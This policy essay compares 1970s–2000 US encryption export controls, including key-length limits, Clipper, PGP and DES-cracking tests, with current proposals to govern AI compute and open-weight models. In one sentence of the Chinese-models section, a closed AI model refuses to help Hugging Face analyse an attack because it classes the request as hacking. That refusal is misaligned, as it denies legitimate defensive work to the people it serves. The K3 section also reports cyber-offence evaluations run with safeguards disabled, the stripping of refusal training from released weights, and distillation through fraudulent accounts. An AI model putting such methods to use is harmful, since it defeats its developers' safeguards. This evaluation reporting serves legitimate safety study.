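# What the fight over encryption controls teaches about governing AI compute

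## Encryption controls before 2000 and AI compute controls now

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with a secret key can read it. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which nobody without the key, including governments, can break in practice. It required licences for exports, capped the length of keys in exported products and promoted devices with built-in government access. By January 2000 it had abandoned most of these limits. There is now a similar argument about compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union places extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. Opponents of such measures cite the encryption episode as proof that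 governments cannot contain a digital technology. Supporters respond that chips differ from encryption because they are physical objects.

### Keys and the end of the government monopoly

In a simple cipher, the sender moves each letter of a message forward in the alphabet by a secret number, called the key. If the key is 3, CAB becomes FDE, and the receiver moves each letter back by 3. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try all 25 shifts in a few minutes. Computer ciphers have far more possible keys, written as strings of bits (ones and zeros). A 3-bit key has 8 possible values and a 4-bit key has 16, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work. If the cipher is well designed, no shortcut beats this search, and key length is a fair measure of strength. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal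 computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in a month or so by the crudest methods. A 56-bit key takes almost no extra effort to use, but finding it takes 2^16 (about 65,000) times as much work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years.

Until the 1970s, the most advanced encryption methods in the United States were secret, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely controlled cryptography policy. Sender and receiver also had to agree on a key in advance over a safe channel, such as a courier, which an army could arrange but two strangers doing business over a computer network could not.

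Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, removed the need for a courier to carry the key. Their method uses arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Suppose Ann and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. Ann picks a secret number, 3, raises 2 to that power and sends Ben the remainder after division by 11, which is 8. Ben does the same with his own secret number, 4, and sends Ann 5. Ann then raises 5 to the power 3, Ben raises 8 to the power 4, and after dividing by 11 both get the remainder 4, which they can use as a shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5 still needs one of the secret powers to work out the key. Anyone can find one by trial when the numbers are this small, but no one had a practical way to do so when they were hundreds of digits long. Such methods are called public-key cryptography, and internet commerce came to depend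 on them.

Diffie and Hellman developed public-key cryptography at a university, and the idea can be explained in a paragraph. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had regarded it as classified, but Diffie and Hellman reached it independently and published it in an engineering journal. The official history in the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* refers to "ominous implications for the intelligence agencies' monopoly on cryptology".

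Attempts to restrain the research itself had little effect. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee warned a professional society that a conference talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The talk went ahead after the university's lawyers reviewed the matter. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but the order did not last. From 1980, researchers could voluntarily submit papers to the agency for comment before publication, and it asked for few changes. According to Diffie and Landau, officials soon concluded that they could control the deployment of cryptography, though not research or publication. Export controls were the means available to them.

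### US controls from the munitions list to January 2000

After the Second World War, the United States ran two export control systems. The State Department licensed munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed "dual-use" goods, which had both civilian and military uses. Cryptography then had hardly any civilian buyers, so it went on the munitions list. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study ordered by Congress, compares how the two departments handled applications. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse an application on broad grounds of national interest. It could disregard foreign availability (whether the customer could buy an equivalent product elsewhere), and no judge could review its decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide and needed specific grounds to refuse. The law required it to consider foreign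 availability, and courts could review its decisions.

Based on talks with senior officials, the National Research Council concluded that the export controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption, which intelligence officials expected to happen eventually. The other was to let the government monitor and influence the commercial market, since firms had to show their products to the authorities before exporting them. The controls also affected American users. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to build and hard to connect with the first. Diffie and Landau explain that many firms therefore sold the exportable version everywhere. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports, but the National Research Council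 also found that export policy was hampering the use of strong encryption in the United States.

Officials loosened the munitions rules in steps from 1983. In the best-known step, in 1992, they agreed to move mass-market software to the more lenient Commerce list if it used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. (The National Research Council names the Software Publishers Association as the other party to the deal; Diffie and Landau name RSA Data Security, the company that owned the ciphers.) The limit was well below the 56 bits of the Data Encryption Standard, which the government had adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. A 40-bit key was too weak to protect a firm's product plans, but the intelligence agencies also had reason to dislike it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, and even weak encryption disrupts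 that selection if enough people use it. Banks could export stronger products for money transactions. The State Department published the detailed conditions for everyone else in a newsletter, which officials could change without formal public comment.

The government tried another approach in April 1993, when the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep the chip's keys in escrow, split between two databases, for investigators with legal authority to tap a line. AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone the year before, and officials wanted to prevent a mass market in phones that police could not tap. Use of Clipper was to be voluntary. The standards agency adopted the standard in February 1994, although nearly all the written comments it received were hostile, and few people bought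 the product. Free software such as the e-mail program PGP already offered much longer keys than the export rules allowed, with none held in escrow.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list on 15 November 1996. In a memorandum that day, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the value of the market to American firms. But *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton 1996) exempted encryption from the rule that required the Commerce Department to consider whether similar products were available abroad, which removed much of the transfer's benefit to exporters. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on licences. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (Bureau of Export Administration 1996) let firms export 56-bit products for two years if they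 committed to building or marketing products from which officials could recover the plain text. The bureau, which handled licences for the Commerce Department, would renew the permission every six months if the firm had met its milestones. It did not control printed source code but still controlled the same code on a disk.

The bargain over key recovery ended before its two-year term was up. In September 1998 the government relaxed controls on exporting 56-bit products, but by then customers expected 128 bits. A year later, with a bill to free encryption exports headed for the floor of the House of Representatives, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation, though one that kept control with the executive branch, since a regulation is easier to reverse than a statute.

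The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January 2000, let firms sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere after a single technical review. They could start shipping 30 days after filing a complete review request unless the bureau objected. Anyone who posted freely available source code only had to tell the bureau where it was, and could do so by e-mail. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product counted as "retail", and the bans on exports to seven states that the US government accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place.

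### Why compute looks easier to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating compute differently from encryption. The paper has nineteen authors, from universities, policy institutes and the AI company OpenAI. It cites the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an early public-key encryption method, as an example of how hard algorithms are to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once published. The paper argues that four properties make compute a better target.

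Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building, permits and a power supply of that size. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users can't occupy it at once. It can be counted in chips or operations. If each of the 20,000 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 a second and takes about 145 days to reach 10^26, the threshold for the first US reporting requirement for AI models. Finally, few firms make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

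These properties apply more to large amounts of compute than to individual chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium, because they emit no radiation. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its customers are running. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and talent, and rate only compute "high" on all four properties, but these ratings are their judgement rather than measurements.

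A deeper difficulty is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as hardware and training methods improve. Some capable systems never needed much. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the American reporting threshold. They expect compute controls to remain effective for the most capable models, as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones, but to stop being effective for any fixed level of ability.

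### Chips, weights and hosted access

A government can try to control AI by regulating the chips, the finished model or the service that a company sells. The encryption precedent does not apply equally to each.

Chips are goods that someone must manufacture, ship and plug in, whereas model weights, the learned numbers that training produces, are a file. Sastry and colleagues judge that a trained model is hard to detect and quantify and only moderately easy to keep from others, although few organisations can produce one at the frontier. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a single copy may take a few dozen. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore skips training, the expensive step that compute controls are meant to catch. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium but admit that the comparison fails here, because a person with published weights and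 moderate skill has most of what he needs, while a would-be bomb maker with a design still lacks the material.

With hosted access, a model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests and get answers, and the provider can ask who they are, meter their use and cut off their access. When customers instead rent chips in a cloud data centre, they run their own programs, and the cloud provider ordinarily sees how much computing they do but not what it is for.

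Encryption software had most in common with AI model weights. It was a file that crossed borders at no cost, and nobody could recall it. But PGP ran on any home computer, and the largest AI models do not. Still, the similarity suggests that the collapse of encryption controls is most relevant to attempts to restrict published models and least relevant to controls on chips.

### Four families of proposals

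Licensing would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model above a certain size, which lawmakers usually express as a compute threshold. The first thresholds did not require permission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act imposes additional requirements above 10^25. The most similar encryption control was the individual munitions licence, which used key length as the dividing line. A compute threshold is easy to administer but becomes outdated, so Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year. They would also reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. More speculative versions of licensing would build the permission requirement into the hardware,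 so that a very large training run could start only if several parties gave cryptographic consent.

Monitoring leaves developers free to train models but requires someone to record who uses large amounts of compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving this task to the companies that rent out computing power, much as governments already make banks and airlines check identities and keep records. These providers know whom they bill, how many chips each customer uses, and for how long. From this they could probably tell a large training run from the everyday operation of a finished model, which needs constant internet traffic to serve its users. They could not verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to its code and data. Biden's order began the process of requiring providers to identify their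 foreign customers only, and Heim and colleagues propose extending the requirement to domestic customers at the frontier. They would also let providers cut off customers who break the rules, which goes beyond monitoring to enforcement.

Export limits require a seller to hold a licence before it ships chips above a stated performance to certain countries or buyers. The Biden administration introduced them for the most capable AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, to hold back Chinese AI. Proposals to tighten them include an international register of chips and location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the location stated on its licence. Another proposal is to design chips that can form fast connections with only a small number of others, so that a buyer could run modest systems but not assemble a giant cluster. Heim and colleagues noted in March 2024 that no such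 chip existed. Foreign availability is as much a problem here as it was for encryption. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts.

Restrictions on weights or access apply to the finished model. A government might require developers to guard weights against theft or obtain a licence before sending them abroad, forbid developers to publish them, or limit who may use a hosted service. Sastry and colleagues call for strong security and for rules that take effect before dangerous weights become widely available, because guarding them afterwards would be pointless. The encryption rules imposed similar restrictions. American officials treated presenting controlled technical data at an open scientific meeting inside the United States as a possible export, legally called a deemed export, because foreigners might be in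 the audience. Requiring official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts regard with particular suspicion.

### Whether a control holds, and what it costs

Any of these measures has to face two questions: does the control hold, and what does it cost in privacy, speech and due process?

The officials behind the encryption controls hoped for delay, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls, too, may decide "not whether but when" a capability becomes available, and to whom. A control that eventually fails may still have succeeded if it slowed its targets and someone used the extra time. Diffie and Landau, who were critical of the export policy, concede that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. A control can also remain law but restrain only the people who obey it.

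Each family of controls has different drawbacks. Monitoring gives more people access to customer information, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield accept that this raises the risk of leaks and of abuse by governments. Rules on publishing weights raise free speech questions, as rules on publishing encryption code did. Licensing of any kind gives officials discretion over who may proceed, so the procedure matters a great deal. For compute controls, Sastry and colleagues recommend public comment on draft rules, review by the courts, regular reassessment and public reports. Encryption exporters could rely on almost none of these safeguards under the munitions list.

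The evidence on both questions is easiest to weigh when sorted by kind, because each kind supports different conclusions. A survey of foreign products shows that a determined buyer had alternatives, but not that buyers used them. A code-breaking test shows what an attack cost on a given date. Police statistics on encrypted wiretaps come from agencies that were asking for more power, which is a reason to check how they counted. A court ruling settles what a government may do, but not whether doing it would have worked. Sorting the evidence also makes it clearer what can be compared across the two cases. Engineers' attacks on key escrow can be compared with their attacks on location checks in chips, but the customs record on AI hardware has no real counterpart for encryption software, which travelled by telephone line.

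## Surveys of foreign encryption products and the spread of open AI models

When the State Department licensed encryption exports, it could disregard whether similar products were available abroad, so companies and academics gathered that evidence themselves by listing every encryption product they could find outside the United States. Opponents of AI restrictions now similarly point to open-weight models from China, which anyone can download.

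### Two counts of foreign encryption products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, identified 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries. They started from a database that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had kept since 1993. To find more products, they posted appeals on newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. This added 149 products to the 656 foreign ones the database held in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that allowed keys longer than the 56 bits of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). At least 54 used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, so foreign makers did not have to wait for American designs.

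Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for an American security company. They had reason to want a high number, but they also printed a list of the products, which anyone could check.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when American and British officials were again asking for exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data. It found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 (63 percent) from outside the United States. Of these foreign products, 44 percent were free. Schneier's appeal to readers of his blog and newsletter helped bring the list to about 600, and the team found the rest on Wikipedia, in app stores and on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

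The foreign total was lower in 2016 than in 1999, although encryption had become far more common. Schneier and colleagues suggest that software had become an international market, in which fewer products could serve everyone. Neither team claimed to have found every product, so the totals cannot show whether supply grew or shrank. The later survey's account of how products move between countries is better evidence. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued it from the published code. In the same year Silent Circle, an American maker of encrypted phone services, moved its headquarters to Switzerland.

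### Quality and use

A list of products does not show whether they were any good. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products comparable on average, drawing on some foreign ones that their company partner had bought or downloaded over the years. But according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), Trusted Information Systems then had brochures for more than 800 products and had obtained fewer than a tenth of them. Schneier and colleagues also relied on marketing material to judge quality.

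When the National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found elementary mistakes. One Danish product used DES, which has a 56-bit key, but had the user type the key as eight characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters had 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible keys, a fifth of the number that a 40-bit key allows. The product could therefore be weaker than the 40-bit American export grade. An Israeli product accepted an empty key. American products were not clearly better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open protected files from four of eight popular American programs.

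Weak foreign encryption products mattered less to the intelligence agencies than the number of foreign products suggested, because the agencies could still read the traffic. But weak products mattered to American exporters just as much as strong ones did. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that customers could not measure a product's strength themselves and sometimes chose a foreign product based on its label.

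The lists also give every product the same weight. Schneier and colleagues count OpenSSL, a code library that web servers around the world rely on, as one product, and a free Algerian library for hobbyists' circuit boards as another. Some foreign makers did reach large markets. Check Point, an Israeli company, led the world firewall market in 1997 with a 23 percent share. Most people, though, used whatever encryption came inside their other software. Netscape offered Americans two versions of its web browser, a free download with encryption weak enough to export and a stronger version sold in shops. The National Research Council found that far more Americans used the download, because it was easier to get. The FBI, which favoured export controls, told the council's committee that they "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales at home, and the committee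 agreed. The controls therefore still affected the many people who used whatever was easiest to get, even though strong encryption was available to anyone who looked for it.

### Estimates of lost American sales

Exporters feared competitors like Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers, and Brokat sold them software that provided it. In a 1998 report that Hoffman and colleagues reprint, an official advisory committee credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms had lost much more than encryption sales.

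Nobody could reliably estimate such losses across the whole industry. A National Research Council committee estimated that the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, roughly the annual sales of products made only for security. Counting all the hardware and software that might contain encryption, the market was worth many tens of billions. The committee could not narrow the range to less than a factor of 100, and it considered such an uncertain estimate a poor basis for policy. Industry groups published their own figures, as did the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, in 1998.

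| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk because firms could not sell software with DES-strength encryption worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion | Possible losses in the year 2000 on encryption products |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion | Possible losses in the year 2000 on the computer systems sold with them |
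| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–96 billion | Direct and indirect losses over five years |

Much of the spread comes from how the estimators valued a lost sale. Suppose a bank turns down a million-dollar computer system because its encryption, worth $20,000, is too weak. The loss is $20,000 if only the encryption counts and $1 million if the whole system does. This explains the gap between the two figures from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of large computer companies.

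Estimators also had to decide which lost sales to blame on the controls. A customer who rejects a bid rarely gives all his reasons, and a firm may never learn of a foreign buyer who avoided American suppliers from the start. The $160 million estimate included only known losses, while the larger figures covered revenue at risk or forecasts for a fast-growing market. The Economic Strategy Institute also counted harm to customers, including companies that passed up cheaper ways of networking because they worried about security (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). The institute's upper figure rose from $96 billion to $140 billion if the government also required key escrow (McCullagh, 1998, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*).

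Even an exact figure for lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* that the economy loses only the gains from the missing trade, which are usually a fraction of the sales, because workers and capital can shift to making other things. The estimates show that the controls had a commercial cost, but their size depends mostly on the definitions used.

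### PGP and the printed book

In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote PGP, an e-mail encryption program with keys longer than the export limit allowed. Customs officers had no practical way to keep such a program in the country. The National Research Council pointed out that a disk with encryption software looked like any other disk, and that a single copy abroad could be copied any number of times.

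The rules did not make clear what counted as an export. In a letter of March 1994, the State Department suggested two ways to post encryption software on the internet legally. The host computer could restrict access to users in the United States and Canada. Or the owner could put the software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes, and display the current name beside a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only. The second method would not have stopped a foreigner who ignored the notice.

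A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann's case for more than a year before dropping it without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press influenced the outcome by publishing PGP's source code as a book. The book used a typeface that scanners could read easily, so that a buyer in any country could scan the pages and rebuild the program. The government did not try to stop the book, which would have meant arguing in court that the First Amendment did not protect it.

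The investigation put one man at risk of prosecution but did nothing about the copies. By 1999 a working group of the internet's standards body was writing an open specification for PGP, from which any programmer could build a compatible program. The 2016 list by Schneier and colleagues includes products from Austria and Belize with PGP in their names. Diffie and Landau see in the case a wider problem with the rules, which officials had designed for finished products from identifiable manufacturers and which did not suit programs that loose groups of volunteers wrote and shared.

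### Kimi K3 and the lag behind closed models

Open-weight models are the closest AI counterpart to PGP. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion numerical parameters, or weights. On 27 July it published the weights under a custom licence which, TechInformed reports, lets other organisations run the model on their own machines.

Between those dates the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well K3 could attack computers, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and the best open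 one until then. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the second test, each model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps, K3 17 and the leading American models 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. No one was defending the network, and its builders had left a path through it, so success there does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run company.

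For these tests, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that the closed models normally have in public use. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, and they overstate how much more useful a closed model would be to a criminal, who would have to get past its safeguards.

Shortly before K3's weights came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag between open and closed models. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. This put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.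 GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, costing about $46 for one run at the simulated company network, compared with $85 for the closed model it matched.

The estimate covers only cyber attacks, and it probably makes the open models look slightly weaker than they are because AISI did not tune them for the tests. It also does not predict how long the next lag will be, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 that open models had not yet matched.

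### The dispute over distillation

American officials immediately accused Moonshot of building K3 through distillation, by training it on the outputs of Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Moonshot denied it and credited its own innovations. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted the charge, because Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. His objection applies only to Fable 5, and Anthropic had made a broader accusation in February 2026, that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

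How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects what a government could do about open models. If they rely on American outputs, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their hosted services better. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic tried to do this in October by stopping users from altering conversation history, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. If Chinese developers can reach the same level alone, such measures would annoy customers and gain little time. Public evidence does not settle how much they depend on distillation. The Decoder suggested it as a possible reason K3 did so much worse than American models on cyber attacks, but K3's general performance came close to theirs.

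Encryption had no such dependence. A programmer in Zurich could build a strong cipher from published papers, without access to any American product.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The encryption rules were meant to keep American products in the country, whereas most proposals made in 2026 would keep Chinese models out of American companies. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had already considered in 2025 whether to add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence before using their technology. After K3 appeared, officials also discussed emergency economic powers, a ban on Chinese models in government systems and warning letters from regulators. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

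Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open models, but Anthropic did not. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei denies that his company ever sought a ban on open models. He proposes instead to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Next Web notes that Anthropic has more to gain commercially from limits on Chinese models than the other companies in the dispute, but adds that this does not make the safety argument wrong.

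By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation, and the proposals under discussion had become milder. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, Reuters reported a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

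None of these measures would take the weights away from anyone abroad, or from a criminal at home who ignores the law. They would mainly affect businesses that obey the law, including some that use the models for defence. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, an American closed model refused to help analyse the attack because it classified the request as hacking. Just Security reports that Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

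### How far the parallel holds

Publishing weights is as irreversible as publishing PGP was. AISI notes that after release the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at chokepoints. Models have more chokepoints than encryption software did.

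The main difference between encryption software and open AI models is in production. One inexperienced programmer wrote PGP, and Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading AI models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and notes that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind them. The strongest open models in the British and American tests came from only three companies, all Chinese. Foreign availability therefore depends on far fewer suppliers than it did in 1999. It could shrink if those companies ran short of chips, or if they or the Chinese government decided to keep future weights private. But American law cannot force them to withhold weights, and the models already published would keep their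 abilities.

Running a model also takes hardware. If each of K3's parameters takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes 35 chips, or 18 if compression halves the file. Few people own that many, but a user can rent them from a cloud provider, which a government can regulate. PGP users didn't need a provider. But smaller open models need less hardware, and the chips may be in a country that imposes no duties on providers.

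Foreign availability matters more for AI in one respect. In 1996 the National Research Council thought companies were unlikely to rely on free software from the internet without a reputable vendor behind it, which limited the threat from programs like PGP. But American companies already use Chinese open models in their products, which is evidence of actual use that the encryption surveys lacked.

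### What a delay of months is worth

Even a short lag between closed and open models can help defenders. If closed models gain a dangerous ability first, companies with access to them can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same ability. AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time. Most of the lag exists without legal controls, because leading developers keep their weights private and their rivals need time to catch up. To be useful, a restriction would have to lengthen the lag, which had been getting shorter according to AISI's figures.

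Critics doubt that restrictions would add much. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Another in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models would probably not slow China, and would push governments, universities and small companies in other countries towards Chinese models. American exporters had made much the same argument about Brokat. This is an argument against limits on American weights, but not against using whatever lag exists.

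The value of the time also depends on the threat. A company can install a software patch within days or weeks if it acts promptly, although Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. In the post that Anthropic published, Amodei gives the example of biology. He fears that a capable model could soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years. A lag of four to seven months would end long before that defence was ready.

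## Code-breaking tests and the short life of numerical limits

American export rules for encryption depended on a number, the length of the key. The first AI rules also use a number, 10^25 or 10^26 training operations. An official can check a number without understanding the product, but its meaning changes as computers get faster and methods improve. For encryption, volunteers measured that change by publicly breaking keys of the permitted length.

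### Breaking 40-bit and 56-bit keys

Each machine can search its own range of keys independently, so doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to try every key.

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, published a recording of an internet session that Netscape's browser had encrypted with an exportable 40-bit key, and challenged the readers of a mailing list to decrypt it. In August, a team and a French researcher working alone, Damien Doligez, found the key about two hours apart. Doligez ran his program for eight days on more than 100 workstations that he could use for free. Netscape valued the computing time at $10,000 or more, but a student later did the same job for $584.

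In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted freer exports, offered prizes for breaking keys of several lengths. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had found the 40-bit key in under three and a half hours, using about 250 idle workstations at the University of California, Berkeley. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." The workstations tried 100 billion keys an hour, so trying all 2^40 keys, about 1.1 trillion, would have taken 11 hours.

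Volunteers on the internet found a 56-bit key in about 90 days in 1997, and another in 39 days early in 1998. Officials had claimed that governments could not read messages encrypted with DES, the 56-bit federal standard, or would need months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. To prove them wrong, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a machine to search for keys. It connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips, which contained more than 37,000 search units, according to the designers' account in Rambus' *DES Key Search*. Each unit tried keys and passed any that gave a plausible result to the computer for stricter checks. The project took less than a year and cost less than $250,000. Most of the money went on design, so a second machine would have been cheaper.

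Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, lists the public tests with their speeds and the share of keys that each team searched.

| Date | Key length | Hardware and cost | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Over 100 workstations, free to the user | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Machines of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
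| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 idle workstations, at little extra cost | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 volunteers' machines at once | 13 days | 58% |
| Mid-1997 | 56 bits | Up to 14,000 volunteers' machines in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers' machines | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The EFF machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours | 25% |
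| January 1999 | 56 bits | The EFF machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 22% |

The last column matters because an attacker may find the key early by luck. The EFF machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. Trying all 2^56 keys, about 7.2 × 10^16, would have taken it 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, and finding the key would have taken half that on average. It was lucky to find the key in 56 hours, about half the average time. Trying all 2^40 keys would have taken it 12 seconds, and trying all 2^128 keys would have taken about 10^20 years.

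By the same arithmetic, the machine would have found about 240 of the 56-bit keys if it had run for three years, at roughly $1,000 each before electricity and staff. Keys of 40 bits would have cost less than two cents each. A company might pay $1,000 to read a rival's bid, though a thief would hardly pay that much to read an ordinary e-mail.

EFF campaigned against the export controls, but nobody had to trust it to accept its result, because RSA had set the puzzle and could check the answer, and EFF published the complete design. It published only on paper, because putting the design online might have broken the export rules. The result did not surprise specialists. Diffie and Hellman had described a $20 million machine in 1977 that would find a DES key every day, and in 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener designed a $1 million machine that would need three and a half hours. But they had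 not built these machines, so officials could dismiss the designs. Officials could also easily dismiss the volunteers' networks, since nobody could secretly ask thousands of strangers to help read a stolen message, but a single machine like EFF's could be run in secret.

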